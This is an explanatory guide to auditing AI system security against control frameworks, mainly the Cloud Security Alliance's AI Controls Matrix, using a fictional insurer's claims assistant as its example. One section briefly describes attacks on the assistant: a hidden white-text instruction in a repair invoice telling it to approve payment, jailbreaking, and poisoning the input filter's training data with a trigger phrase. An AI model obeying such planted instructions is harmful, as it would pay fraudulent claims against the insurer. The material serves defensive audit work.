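# Auditing the security controls of AI systems against a control matrix

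## How a cloud security audit works and what it assumes

A cloud security audit is an independent examination of the measures a cloud provider uses to protect its customers' data and systems. A company that rents storage, computing power or software over the internet hands responsibility for part of its own security to the provider. The audit gives the company some reason to believe the provider's claims about its security.

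A control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects a security failure, such as a lock on a server room or a monthly review of who holds administrator rights. A control objective is a statement of what a control must achieve. For example, a lock, a badge reader or a guard might meet the objective "Only authorised staff can enter the server room". Auditors test against the objective because providers may meet it in different ways.

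A control matrix is a list of control objectives, grouped by domain (such as access, encryption or staff) and assigned to the parties responsible for them. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, publishes the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) for cloud services. Version 4.1 has 207 entries, according to the Alliance's *Introductory Guidance to CCM* (2026), which also explains how provider and customer divide responsibility for them. The Alliance calls the entries "controls", though most are control objectives.

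One examination of a cloud provider, with a report that every customer can read, is cheaper and less intrusive than a separate inspection by each customer. A large provider has thousands of customers, and a customer who searched the logs and access lists of a shared system would see information belonging to others. Few customers employ people who could judge what they found. The value of the shared report depends on the examiner, whom the provider chooses and pays. For SOC 2, the best-known kind of report, US state law requires the examiner to be a licensed certified public accountant (CPA), who is subject to rules on independence, ethics and expertise. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), explains this in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, and says the assurance is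 on a par with that of a financial audit. The AICPA issues the standards for SOC 2, so it has an interest in the comparison.

### One control, from objective to conclusion

When an employee leaves a cloud provider, their access should end, because an intruder who has the password to an open account looks like a legitimate user. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *IAM-07* lists removing leavers' access as a defence against the attack technique "Valid Accounts". The CCM uses the code IAM-07 for this objective, and the Alliance has carried it over into its newer catalogue for AI systems, where it reads "De-provision or modify identity access in a timely manner."

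The word "timely" sets no specific time limit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) keep the four audit steps of the CCM. The auditor determines whether the provider has a process for removing access, whether it has defined a time limit, whether the process also covers people who change jobs internally, and whether staff follow the process within the limit. csf.tools' *IAM-07* lists the same four steps with an earlier wording of the objective, so the procedure is settled. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)*, from the US government's catalogue for cloud services that federal agencies use, also lets each organisation set its own period for disabling a former employee's access. A provider might choose 24 hours, for example.

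The auditor first assesses design effectiveness, meaning whether the control would meet its objective if it ran as described. On paper, the personnel department records a last working day, a nightly program passes the name to the identity system, and the identity system disables the account. The auditor looks for gaps in this procedure. Contractors may never appear in the personnel records, or an access key that a leaver created for a program may keep working after the account is disabled. Under the Alliance's guidelines, the auditor confirms that revocation covers programming interfaces, consoles and storage. Gaps like these are design faults, so they remain even if staff follow the procedure perfectly.

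The clearest public account of such testing comes from financial auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies, and its *AS 2201* covers their audits of controls over financial reporting. SOC 2 work follows the AICPA's attestation standards instead, but it also tests both design and operation. To test design, PCAOB recommends a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one case from beginning to end, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and questions the staff at each important step. For the leaver control, the case is one departed employee.

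The auditor separately tests operating effectiveness, which is whether the control ran as described throughout the audit period. This requires the population, the complete set of items from which to draw a sample. For a control that disables leavers' accounts, the population is everyone who left during the period. The list should come from payroll or personnel records, because a list of disabled accounts would omit anyone whose account was not disabled. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on audit sampling, similarly explains that an auditor who samples only recorded bills cannot discover unrecorded ones.

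The auditor draws a sample from that list, ideally from the whole period, giving every leaver a chance of selection. For each name, the auditor compares the end of employment with the time the system disabled the account. If the gap is three days, the item is a deviation, meaning a sampled item for which the control did not work as described. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, an item that the auditor cannot check because records are missing ordinarily counts as a deviation too. The cause of a deviation matters as well as the number of deviations, because a removal that someone delayed on purpose is a more serious problem than a single late removal during a holiday week.

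The PCAOB accepts that an individual control can be effective without working every time, because internal control never gives absolute assurance. Auditors use both arithmetic and judgement to decide how many deviations are too many.

### Three ways of gathering evidence

Security assessors often sort their work by the three methods in Special Publication 800-53A, a manual for assessing security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released the manual's fifth revision in January 2022 (NIST, 2022). To *examine* is to check, review, observe or analyse something, for example by reading the leaver policy or inspecting the time stamps. To *interview* is to hold discussions with individuals or groups that clarify matters or lead the assessor to evidence. To *test* is to exercise something under specified conditions and compare its actual behaviour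 with what was expected. For example, an assessor could set up a dummy employee, record a departure, and try the password the next day.

Each procedure applies these methods to specific objects. In the previous edition, NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, the assessor begins with "determination statements" taken from the text of the control, so every finding can be traced to a requirement. The assessor then chooses methods and objects, which are documents, technical mechanisms, activities and people.

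PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance. In re-performance, the auditor carries out the control independently and compares the results. For example, the auditor might use the payroll to work out which accounts should be closed, then check them against the live system. Inquiry alone is never enough. An administrator's assurance that accounts are always closed the same day does little more than help the auditor decide where to look.

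NIST defines assessment as determining how far controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended, and produce the desired outcome. The last two criteria are nearly the same when the control is removing a former employee's access, because disabling the account and its keys locks that person out. They can differ for other controls. A filter, for example, may run all year exactly as its makers intended and still let attacks through.

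### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that the control fails for a fraction p of all leavers. If the auditor draws n of them at random from a large population, the chance that the sample contains no deviation at all is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a clean sample unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

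When a sample contains no exceptions, the upper limit on the exception rate is 11.3% for 25 items and 4.9% for 60. So an auditor who finds no late removals of access among 60 sampled leavers has not shown that there were none. If the provider had 400 leavers in the year, a rate of 4.9% would mean that about nineteen people kept their access too long. The auditor can claim that if the rate were above 4.9%, a sample with no late removals would occur less than one time in twenty. The formula does not include population size, so a sample of 60 gives nearly the same limit for 40,000 leavers as for 400, although the true limit is slightly lower for small populations.

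The same reasoning extends to samples with deviations in them, though the equation then needs more terms.

| Items in sample | Upper limit, no deviations | One deviation | Two deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% | 23.1% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |

Auditors compare the upper limit with a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviation they would accept without changing their view of the control. PCAOB suggests 5% or less where the auditor wants a high degree of assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more where other tests support the conclusion. Its example uses 60 items and a tolerable rate of 5%. If the auditor finds no deviations, the risk is acceptably low. If there are two or more, it may be unacceptably high because, as the table shows, two deviations in 60 put the upper limit at twice the tolerable rate. The example does not cover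 exactly one deviation, which is left to the auditor's judgement.

Large firms work within similar bounds. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national offices of six international accounting firms about their financial audits. The firms typically plan for no deviations, and most set confidence at 90% to 95% and the tolerable deviation rate at 5% to 10%. The resulting samples range from 22 to 59 items, so two firms that both report "no exceptions" may have ruled out different failure rates.

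The firms also differ over what to do when a deviation appears. Two let the auditor double the sample and accept the control if there are no further deviations. One deviation in 120 items gives a limit of 3.9%, which supports this approach, although drawing a second sample only when the first contains a deviation weakens the guarantee somewhat. Another firm expects a larger sample to contain more deviations, so it seldom enlarges the sample and is more likely to change its other planned tests. Several firms look for a compensating control, a different measure that would catch the same failure. For example, if a leaver's account was left open, a quarterly review of all open accounts might catch it.

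Accountants developed audit sampling for financial records, but security auditors also use it routinely. The audit firm Linford & Co, for example, describes sampling as the way to test controls in SOC 2 examinations.

### What the customer receives

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. In a SOC 2 examination, a CPA evaluates a provider against one or more of five sets of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The provider and the CPA may agree on any combination, so two SOC 2 reports can cover different criteria.

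The reports come in two types. The Secure Controls Framework's *What is the difference between SOC 2 Type I and Type II?* explains that a Type 1 report evaluates whether controls are suitably designed at a point in time. A Type 2 report also evaluates whether they operated effectively over a period, typically six to twelve months, and most large corporate customers require it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025) makes the same distinction for SOC 1 reports, which cover controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. For example, a Type 1 report could show that the provider had a workable procedure for departing staff on 30 June, but a Type 2 report would test whether anyone followed it in the months before. The sampling arithmetic applies only to Type 2.

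Both types are attestations, an accountant's signed opinion on controls. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to choose and maintain its controls. A certification body audits that system and issues a certificate if it meets the standard. arc42's *SOC 2* points out that SOC 2 yields no certificate, only an examination report that the provider shares with customers.

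A SOC 2 report can give a customer more detail than an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a SOC 2 report with an opinion on operating effectiveness includes the CPA's tests and their results. A customer could read, for example, that the auditor checked 25 leavers and found one whose access was removed late. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the management system as a whole, so a customer who sees only the certificate learns nothing about individual leavers. Either kind of audit can include a control matrix. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR Certification* (2025), certification bodies assess a provider against the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) as part of an ISO/IEC 27001 assessment.

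### Five assumptions behind the sample

Drawing a conclusion about a year's operation from 60 clean items requires five assumptions in addition to the formula. These assumptions are inferred from the procedure and do not come from any auditing standard.

1. The auditor can list the population.
2. The control acts the same way each time.
3. The sample represents the cases that matter.
4. A working control keeps working until someone changes it.
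5. There is an agreed pass mark.

The leaver control roughly meets all of them. Payroll supplies the list of leavers, because it records whom the company has stopped paying. The people usually missing from that list are contractors and people on loan from other firms, and an auditor can look for them in contracts and badge records.

Consistency is easiest to defend when a control is automated. The nightly job does the same thing whenever it gets the same departure record, so an auditor can learn a good deal about every later run from one careful test. Audit practice reflects this. The PCAOB generally treats an automated control as lower risk if the general controls over the computer systems are effective, and Christensen and colleagues found that firms sample automated controls less often than manual ones. An administrator who closes accounts by hand is less consistent. But the record of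 each removal is fixed, so an auditor who checks the same item twice gets the same answer, and can use a random sample to estimate how often the administrator is late.

Random sampling is weaker on representativeness, because it gives a departed receptionist the same weight as a departed engineer who could delete customers' data. Auditors can correct for this by checking every leaver who had privileged access and sampling the rest. Sampling benefits most from the fact that leavers do not usually arrange their departures to defeat the control. The cases arise from ordinary working life, so next year's will probably resemble this year's. An employee who sets up a hidden second account before resigning is an exception, and sampling departure records is a poor way to catch that person.

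The leaver control is also stable. If nobody changes the nightly program or the personnel system, a test result from March is decent evidence about June. An auditor who tests before the end of the period still has to ask about significant changes since the test, and the PCAOB allows inquiry alone where the risk is low. The provider's own change records then supply much of the remaining evidence.

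The audit has two pass marks. The provider set the 24-hour limit, which defines what counts as a deviation, and the auditor set the tolerable rate, which defines how many deviations are acceptable. Neither number measures harm, since one forgotten administrator account may do more damage than nineteen forgotten mailboxes. Both are conventions, but the auditor can reach a conclusion because the provider, auditor and customer all understand them.

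Besides having their records sampled, cloud providers commission penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. The specialists attack where the defences look weakest instead of drawing cases at random from a population, so the test yields no rate of deviation. Three weeks without a break-in therefore can't support an upper limit of 4.9% on that rate. They show only that these specialists, with this much time and access, did not get in. The superseded edition of NIST's manual already had an appendix of penetration testing guidelines. The Cloud Security Alliance lists penetration test reports among the evidence that an auditor may inspect for secure software development. For privacy technologies, it has the auditor verify that outside testers attack the infrastructure periodically. Cloud auditors thus already use both sampling and penetration tests,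 and audits of AI systems differ partly in how much of the conclusion has to rest on the attacks.

### A claims assistant and the attacks on it

Our example is a fictional insurer that uses an assistant to handle small insurance claims. The assistant is built around a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The insurer rents the model from an outside developer and reaches it over an API, an interface through which one program calls another. The insurer can send text and read the answer, but it cannot look inside the model.

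The insurer has added three components of its own around the rented model. The first is a document store of policy terms, letters and repair invoices, which the assistant searches, adding what it finds to the model's input. The second is a pair of tools that let the model read a claim and issue a small payment. The third is an input filter that screens incoming text and blocks what looks like an attack. The filter is also a model, which the insurer made by fine-tuning an open-weight model (one whose numerical parameters anyone can download), that is, training it further on the insurer's own examples.

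An ordinary audit suits much of this system. Some employees can edit the document store or raise the payment limit, and an auditor can test whether they lose that access when they leave, just as at a cloud provider. The input filter is harder to audit this way, because strangers write the text it judges, and some of them want it to fail.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input so that the model follows it instead of its real instructions. A claimant might add a line of white text to a repair invoice, telling the assistant to approve the payment. Once the invoice is in the document store, the attacker doesn't need to interact with the assistant.

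Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model does what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is usually the user, and the target is the model's training rather than the insurer's instructions.

Data poisoning means planting false or malicious examples in a model's training data. Someone who could add examples to the filter's training set might label attacks containing a certain odd phrase as harmless, then later include that phrase in an attack to get it past the filter.

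Model theft means copying a model's parameters or building a close imitation of the model from its answers to many queries. The rented model's developer holds its parameters, but the filter's parameters are stored on the insurer's own servers. A thief who stole them could keep testing attacks on the copy until one worked.

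## Choosing the controls to audit against

Before the auditor tests the claims assistant, the insurer and the auditor have to agree on criteria, the list of objectives the auditor will judge the controls against. If the list omits hidden text in documents, the auditor has no reason to test the assistant with an invoice that contains it, and the insurer could receive a clean report on an assistant that pays fraudulent claims.

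The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a free catalogue of controls to audit against, the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), which extends its Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) to AI systems that run in the cloud. *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) describes version 1.0, which has 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 objectives, also in 18 domains (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026).

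### The structure of the matrix

Seventeen of the domains come from the CCM and cover matters such as access, encryption, data centres and staff. The eighteenth, Model Security, is new to the AICM. Each objective has a code, a title, a short specification and five attributes that *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) calls pillars.

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Control type | AI-specific; AI and cloud; cloud-specific |
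| Applicability and ownership | The party responsible, and the layer concerned: AI operations, model, orchestrated services or application |
| Architectural relevance | Physical, network, compute, storage, application, data |
| Lifecycle relevance | Preparation, development, evaluation and validation, deployment, delivery, retirement |
| Threat category | Model manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive data, model theft, service failure, insecure supply chain, insecure apps or plugins, denial of service, loss of governance or compliance |

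An auditor can filter the spreadsheet by these attributes. For example, the auditor could select the threat "data poisoning" and the lifecycle stage "development" to find objectives relevant to poisoning of the input filter's training set. The labels show only relevance, so an objective labeled "model theft" might require a strong barrier against theft or just a policy on it.

The Model Security domain has 13 objectives. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* reproduces their titles free online. Three concern the model's documentation. Five concern the model's files and the process that produces them: securing the training pipeline, scanning model files, checking their integrity, verifying signatures and ownership, and using a safe file format. Some formats are unsafe because they can carry code that runs when someone opens the file. Two objectives cover analysing adversarial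 attacks and hardening the model against them. The other three cover continuous monitoring, model failure, and the risks of using an open model.

Most of these are pipeline-level controls, which apply to what goes into a model or carries it to users. Model-level controls apply to what the model accepts or produces, and most of the AICM's objectives for them are in other domains. Application and Interface Security contains Input Validation, Output Validation, Agents Security Boundaries and Prompt Differentiation, which Bregkou describes as a control against prompt injection. Guardrails is in Threat and Vulnerability Management, and the objectives on monitoring inputs and outputs are in Logging and Monitoring. An auditor who tested only the Model Security domain would miss most of the controls that matter for the doctored invoice.

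Some codes changed between versions. AIS-08 is Input Validation in version 1.0.3, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists AIS-08 as API Security in version 1.1 and Input Validation as AIS-09. The objective on a service bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a service, moved from STA-16 to STA-09. An audit report that cites a code without a version could therefore refer to either of two objectives.

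The Cloud Security Alliance also publishes the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which an organisation uses to assess itself against the matrix. It has 320 questions, so some objectives have more than one. It gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as an example, and includes a section for the organisation to justify its answers and supply evidence. Without that evidence, a "yes" is about as useful to an auditor as an answer in an interview. The insurer may find the questionnaire more useful for questioning the developer of the rented model, whose systems the insurer cannot inspect.

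### How much of it is cloud security

Most of the matrix is ordinary cloud security. In *Enhancing Trust in AI*, Taylor (2025) counts 37 AI-specific controls in version 1.0, 183 that overlap with cloud controls, and 22 that apply only to the cloud. Taylor works for Coalfire, which offers assessments against the AICM. These figures add up to 242, one short of the official total, and neither Catteddu's announcement of version 1.0 nor Bregkou's of version 1.1 gives a breakdown that explains the difference.

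Subtraction gives a separate estimate of the AI-specific share for version 1.1. Bregkou calls the AICM a superset of the CCM, which has 207 entries. If so, 40 of the AICM's 247 objectives go beyond the CCM. Thirteen of those make up the Model Security domain, and the other 27 are spread over the older domains. By either method, the AI-specific share is about 15% or 16%. Version 1.0.3 has 13 objectives on model security, fewer than it has on encryption and keys (21), data centres (15) or devices such as laptops (14).

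The cloud objectives are still relevant to an AI system because they govern who can edit the insurer's document store and who can reach the servers that hold its filter. If the insurer has recently had a cloud audit, though, the auditor may be able to reuse part of that work.

The counts also understate how much of the audit work is new, because an objective can keep its general wording but require different tests. For instance, the objective on remediation requires a plan for correcting audit findings, a requirement familiar to any cloud provider. Under the Alliance's guidelines for model providers, the auditor also verifies that the provider re-tests a corrected model, including under attack where applicable, so the same plan requires more evidence.

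### What other frameworks would have the auditor test

We can compare the alternatives by asking what an auditor would have to test under each one for the invoice with a hidden instruction.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, as ISO/IEC 27001 is for information security management systems. The insurer would need to show that it had considered risks such as prompt injection, decided what to do about them, and reviewed the results. An auditor could find that the management system met the standard without trying an attack on the filter. Bregkou describes the standard's control objectives as high-level and offers the AICM as guidance for carrying them out. The audit firm Schellman similarly presents the AICM as an expansion of ISO/IEC 42001, with additional controls on matters such as human oversight and data governance.

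The SOC 2 criteria, which the AICPA calls the Trust Services Criteria, have no AI-specific part. They cover general matters such as access, system operations and changes to software, and the organisation chooses its own controls to meet them. If the insurer listed its input filter as one of those controls, the accountant would test it, but the insurer could leave the filter out if its other controls met the criteria. Someone who knows only that the insurer has a SOC 2 report therefore can't tell whether anyone examined the filter.

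AIC4 is a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). It builds on C5, BSI's catalogue for cloud services, so an auditor tests the AI criteria in addition to a full set of general cloud criteria. Its approach is the closest to the AICM's. BSI first published AIC4 in 2021, before language models that read documents and issue payments were in common use, so it suits the claims assistant less well.

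AIUC-1 is a certification standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, so it suits an assistant that can issue payments. According to Bregkou, the version for the second quarter of 2026 leaves general security to ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27701 (a privacy standard) and SOC 2. An AIUC-1 audit would therefore concentrate on the assistant, and the insurer would need another audit for its staff, servers and backups. Bregkou also lists seven AI-specific points on which the AICM goes further than AIUC-1, including prompt injection "as a positive control". Bregkou's employer publishes the AICM, so an insurer choosing between the two should compare the texts for itself.

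HITRUST, a US organisation best known for certifying security in health care, offers an AI security assessment as an add-on to its general security assessments. The assessor tests AI-specific requirements as well as the general ones. The add-on would mainly appeal to an insurer that already undergoes HITRUST assessments for its health business.

NIST is developing two further documents, but neither is ready to serve as audit criteria. The first is a set of control overlays that adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, to particular kinds of AI system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned use cases. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) Three of the use cases fit parts of the insurer's system. The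 assistant is a language model adapted for a purpose, its payment tool makes it an agent, and its filter sorts text into attacks and harmless messages, the kind of task NIST calls predictive.

NIST had aimed to release the first draft overlay for public comment early in the US government's 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) described as material for a planned series of reports. That outline was still the most advanced document on the project's page in October 2026. Organisations will be able to choose which suggestions to adopt, so an auditor would first have to establish which ones the insurer had adopted.

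NIST's other document, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), is a preliminary draft organised around the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that one of the profile's three focus areas, "Secure", concerns the risks of bringing an AI system into an organisation. NIST planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026, and says the finished profile will suggest which actions to prioritise. Those suggestions would help the insurer plan its defences, but an auditor needs something more definite to test, such as a requirement that the filter screen every document before the assistant reads it.

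### What a mapping shows

Organisations often have to satisfy several frameworks at once, so publishers produce mappings, tables that pair entries in one framework with entries on the same subject in another. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* (2025) is meant to identify gaps and overlaps and to help organisations with an AIUC-1 certificate meet the AICM's requirements. Bregkou reports how many of the 247 objectives in version 1.1 of the AICM each of five frameworks covers.

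| Framework | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1, second quarter of 2026 | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1 | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

These counts measure how much of the AICM also appears in the other framework, not what the other framework contains that the AICM lacks. Catteddu wrote in 2025 that the Alliance would add reverse mappings to find such gaps. A low count may also reflect a deliberate choice of scope. Of the 104 objectives that AIUC-1 does not cover, 97 are general security matters that it leaves to other standards.

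The counts also depend on how generously the person comparing the texts reads them. Only five AICM objectives are counted as missing from ISO/IEC 42001, a standard about managing AI. Version 1.0.3 of the AICM had 36 objectives on encryption, keys and data centres, so most of these were presumably counted as at least partly covered. A broad requirement to manage an AI system's resources might be read as covering them, but it would not lead an auditor to check whether the insurer had replaced an encryption key on time.

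Even a sound mapping between two frameworks doesn't establish that evidence for one will satisfy the other. For example, the specification for AIS-05, Application Security Testing, begins "Implement a testing strategy, including criteria for acceptance of new information systems". A separate coverage analysis by Open Security Architecture pairs AIS-05 with the controls for penetration testing, vulnerability scanning, and developer testing in NIST's Special Publication 800-53. The pairing is reasonable because all four controls concern finding weaknesses in software before an attacker does.

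Suppose the insurer hired penetration testers in March. They attacked its claims website, login page and servers, and found two flaws, which the insurer fixed. Their report is good evidence for NIST's penetration testing control. Under the Alliance's guidelines for model providers, an auditor checking AIS-05 should also ensure that adversarial testing takes place, with evasion, extraction, poisoning and misuse as examples. Evading the insurer's filter would mean wording an attack so that the filter lets it through, and extracting the filter would mean building a copy of it from its answers. The testers tried neither, so their report supports only part of AIS-05.

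Open Security Architecture notes much the same gap. The AIS-05 specification doesn't mention models, and the requirement for adversarial testing appears in the audit steps. Someone who compared only the specifications of the two frameworks could therefore miss the gap and conclude that the March report was enough.

Evidence is easier to reuse when the two tests are nearly the same. Open Security Architecture pairs IAM-07, the objective on removing leavers' access, with NIST's control on personnel termination. An auditor could use one sample of leavers for both if it covered the systems and period of both audits. If the audits set different time limits for closing an account, the auditor would also have to check each removal against both limits.

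Mappings can also be wrong. In Open Security Architecture's analysis, the entry for Prompt Differentiation covers fairness testing and explainability, which have little to do with prompt injection. Other nearby entries are also mismatched, such as the one for Source Code Management, which describes monitoring a model while it runs. An insurer that followed this mapping might collect reports on bias as evidence that its assistant could resist a doctored invoice. The analysis's average coverage of 74.4% for the whole AICM includes the mismatched entries.

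Mappings are still a good way to find objectives that an auditor might otherwise forget. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. An auditor can look up the controls for a known vulnerability, then read the original text of each one to decide what evidence to collect.

### The choice for the claims assistant

Version 1.1 of the AICM is the best choice for the claims assistant because the insurer faces both ordinary security failures and attacks on the model, and the AICM has objectives for both in one catalogue. The Alliance has also published audit steps for these objectives, so the insurer and the auditor have a common starting point for discussing evidence.

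The auditor would not test all 247 objectives with equal effort. The attributes and titles help identify the ones most relevant to each part of the assistant.

| Part of the assistant | AICM objectives that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Rented model | Supply Chain Risk Management; Service Bill of Material |
| Document store | User Access Review; Data Integrity Check; Prompt Differentiation |
| Tools for reading claims and issuing payments | Agents Security Boundaries; Agent Access Restriction; Human Supervision |
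| Input filter | Open Model Risk Assessment; Data Poisoning Prevention and Detection; Input Validation; Robustness against Adversarial Attack |

AIUC-1 is the strongest alternative. If the insurer already had a recent SOC 2 report covering the servers and staff behind the assistant, AIUC-1 could add the AI-specific tests without repeating the rest. Without such a report, the insurer would have to arrange two audits and make sure that together they left nothing out. ISO/IEC 42001 would be the better choice if the insurer's main concern were governing AI across the company. The insurer could also obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but this would not replace tests of the assistant.

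The AICM's specification for Input Validation requires an organisation to "validate, filter, modify or block, as necessary, input against adversarial patterns", in line with its own policies and the law, but it does not specify how many attacks a filter may miss. The word "timely" left a similar gap in the leaver control, which the provider could fill by choosing 24 hours, but the insurer has no comparable convention to follow for the filter. Before the auditor begins, the insurer should write down the failure rate it will accept and the kinds of attack to which that rate applies, because a limit chosen after seeing the results would prove very little.

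The insurer and the auditor should also record the version of the matrix in their contract and use it for the whole audit period. The Alliance is working on an addition about catastrophic risks from AI, which has little bearing on small insurance payments. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026), the Alliance planned to write auditable control language by September 2026, develop validation methods by December, and run pilot assessments in the first half of 2027. If a later version adds an objective that the insurer needs, the two parties can agree to include it and record the date from which it applies.

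## Setting the scope and agreeing the auditor's access

The insurer and the auditor, using version 1.1 of the AICM as their criteria, next decide which objectives the insurer is responsible for, which components the audit covers, and what the auditor may see. These decisions are harder than in a cloud audit because the insurer rents the model, so whether a doctored invoice succeeds depends partly on a system that another company owns.

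### Five roles, several of them the insurer's

The AICM divides responsibility among five roles, and an organisation can hold more than one. Suppose the insurer rents its document storage from a cloud provider.

| Role | What the organisation does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models, including fine-tuned ones | The developer of the rented model; the insurer, for its filter |
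| Orchestrated service provider | Supplies the platform that integrates and governs models | The insurer, which built its own |
| Application provider | Builds the application that people use | The insurer |
| AI customer | Uses AI services, platforms or applications | The insurer, as the developer's customer |
| Cloud service provider | Runs the infrastructure underneath | The company that rents out the storage |

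The insurer is mainly an application provider. It is also, in effect, its own orchestrated service provider, because of the code that searches the document store and passes the results to the model. The Cloud Security Alliance has a separate document for that role, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026). The auditor should also treat the insurer as the filter's model provider, because the insurer trained the filter, even though it doesn't distribute it.

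Each role has its own audit steps, so the choice of role changes the audit. For AIS-04, the objective on secure development, the Cloud Security Alliance has a model provider's auditor obtain a list of every model developed or modified during the period and check it against other records. The AIS-04 steps in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) include no such check. An auditor who treated the insurer only as an application provider could complete every AIS-04 step without learning how many versions of the filter existed.

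### Dividing the controls

Six objectives, STA-02 to STA-07, concern the AICM's Shared Security Responsibility Model, a written division of security duties between suppliers and customers. STA-05 is the most useful to the auditor. Under it, an application provider records, for every AICM objective, whether it owns the objective, inherits it from a supplier, or leaves it to its customers. The Alliance has the auditor test those ownership claims and look for gaps.

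The other five support that record. The insurer must have a policy on shared responsibility (STA-02), apply the division of responsibilities throughout its supply chain (STA-03), and give guidance to its own customers (STA-04). It must also review the documents at least once a year or after a significant change (STA-06), and operate and assess its own share of the controls (STA-07). The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) also require the auditor to check that the insurer, as the buyer, has obtained its suppliers' responsibility documents, formally accepted them, and asked about anything unclear.

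For the claims assistant, part of the STA-05 record might look like this.

| Control | Who is responsible | The insurer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the payment tool | Insurer | All of it |
| Checking the filter's training data for poisoned examples | Insurer | All of it |
| Separating instructions from documents | Insurer and developer | Put documents in the part of the input that the developer sets aside for data |
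| Logging inputs and outputs | Insurer and developer | Keep its own logs for as long as it needs them |
| Training the rented model against misuse | Developer (inherited) | Choose the model and test its behaviour |
| Protecting the rented model's parameters | Developer (inherited) | None |
| Guarding the data centre that holds the documents | Cloud provider (inherited) | None |

Each party to a shared control usually has to implement it separately. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* label the separation of test and production environments as shared between four of the roles, all except the AI customer. In practice each party has to separate its own environments, and the auditor needs evidence for each. Problems tend to arise where each party relies on the other. The developer might delete its request logs after 30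 days because it assumes customers keep their own, while the insurer keeps none because it assumes the developer does.

An application provider can fully hand over few of the AI-specific duties. HITRUST's *Shared responsibility for… AI?* sorts the 44 requirements in its AI security certification by whether a company can inherit its AI supplier's assessment results. Four are fully inheritable and 21 partly, so 40 leave the application provider with at least some work. A company can inherit results only if its supplier takes part in HITRUST's programme and has had the same requirements assessed.

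The insurer can inherit even less, because it trains its own filter. HITRUST's example of a fully inheritable requirement is extra protection of training data to make a model more robust. The insurer can fully inherit that requirement for the rented model, but must meet it itself for the filter.

### When the auditor cannot test an inherited control

The insurer depends on the developer having trained the rented model to resist prompt injection, but neither the insurer nor its auditor can inspect that training. The auditor can start with the service agreement, which STA-11 requires to include a right to audit and to third-party assessment. An insurer that accepted a large developer's standard terms may have no such right. The auditor would then report that the insurer does not meet STA-11, and would have to rely on whatever reports the developer shares with its customers.

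If the developer supplies a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the auditor reads its system description to find out what the accountant examined. The Alliance has auditors confirm that the scope of such reports includes the environments where the provider trains its models, its data pipelines and its deployment infrastructure. For application providers, it also has auditors check whether AI-specific risks were in scope.

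Many of a developer's controls concern hosting, such as staff accounts on the servers, encryption of traffic, and backups. A report limited to these would be good evidence that outsiders cannot easily read the insurer's requests, but it would not cover who could alter the training data or whether the model obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice.

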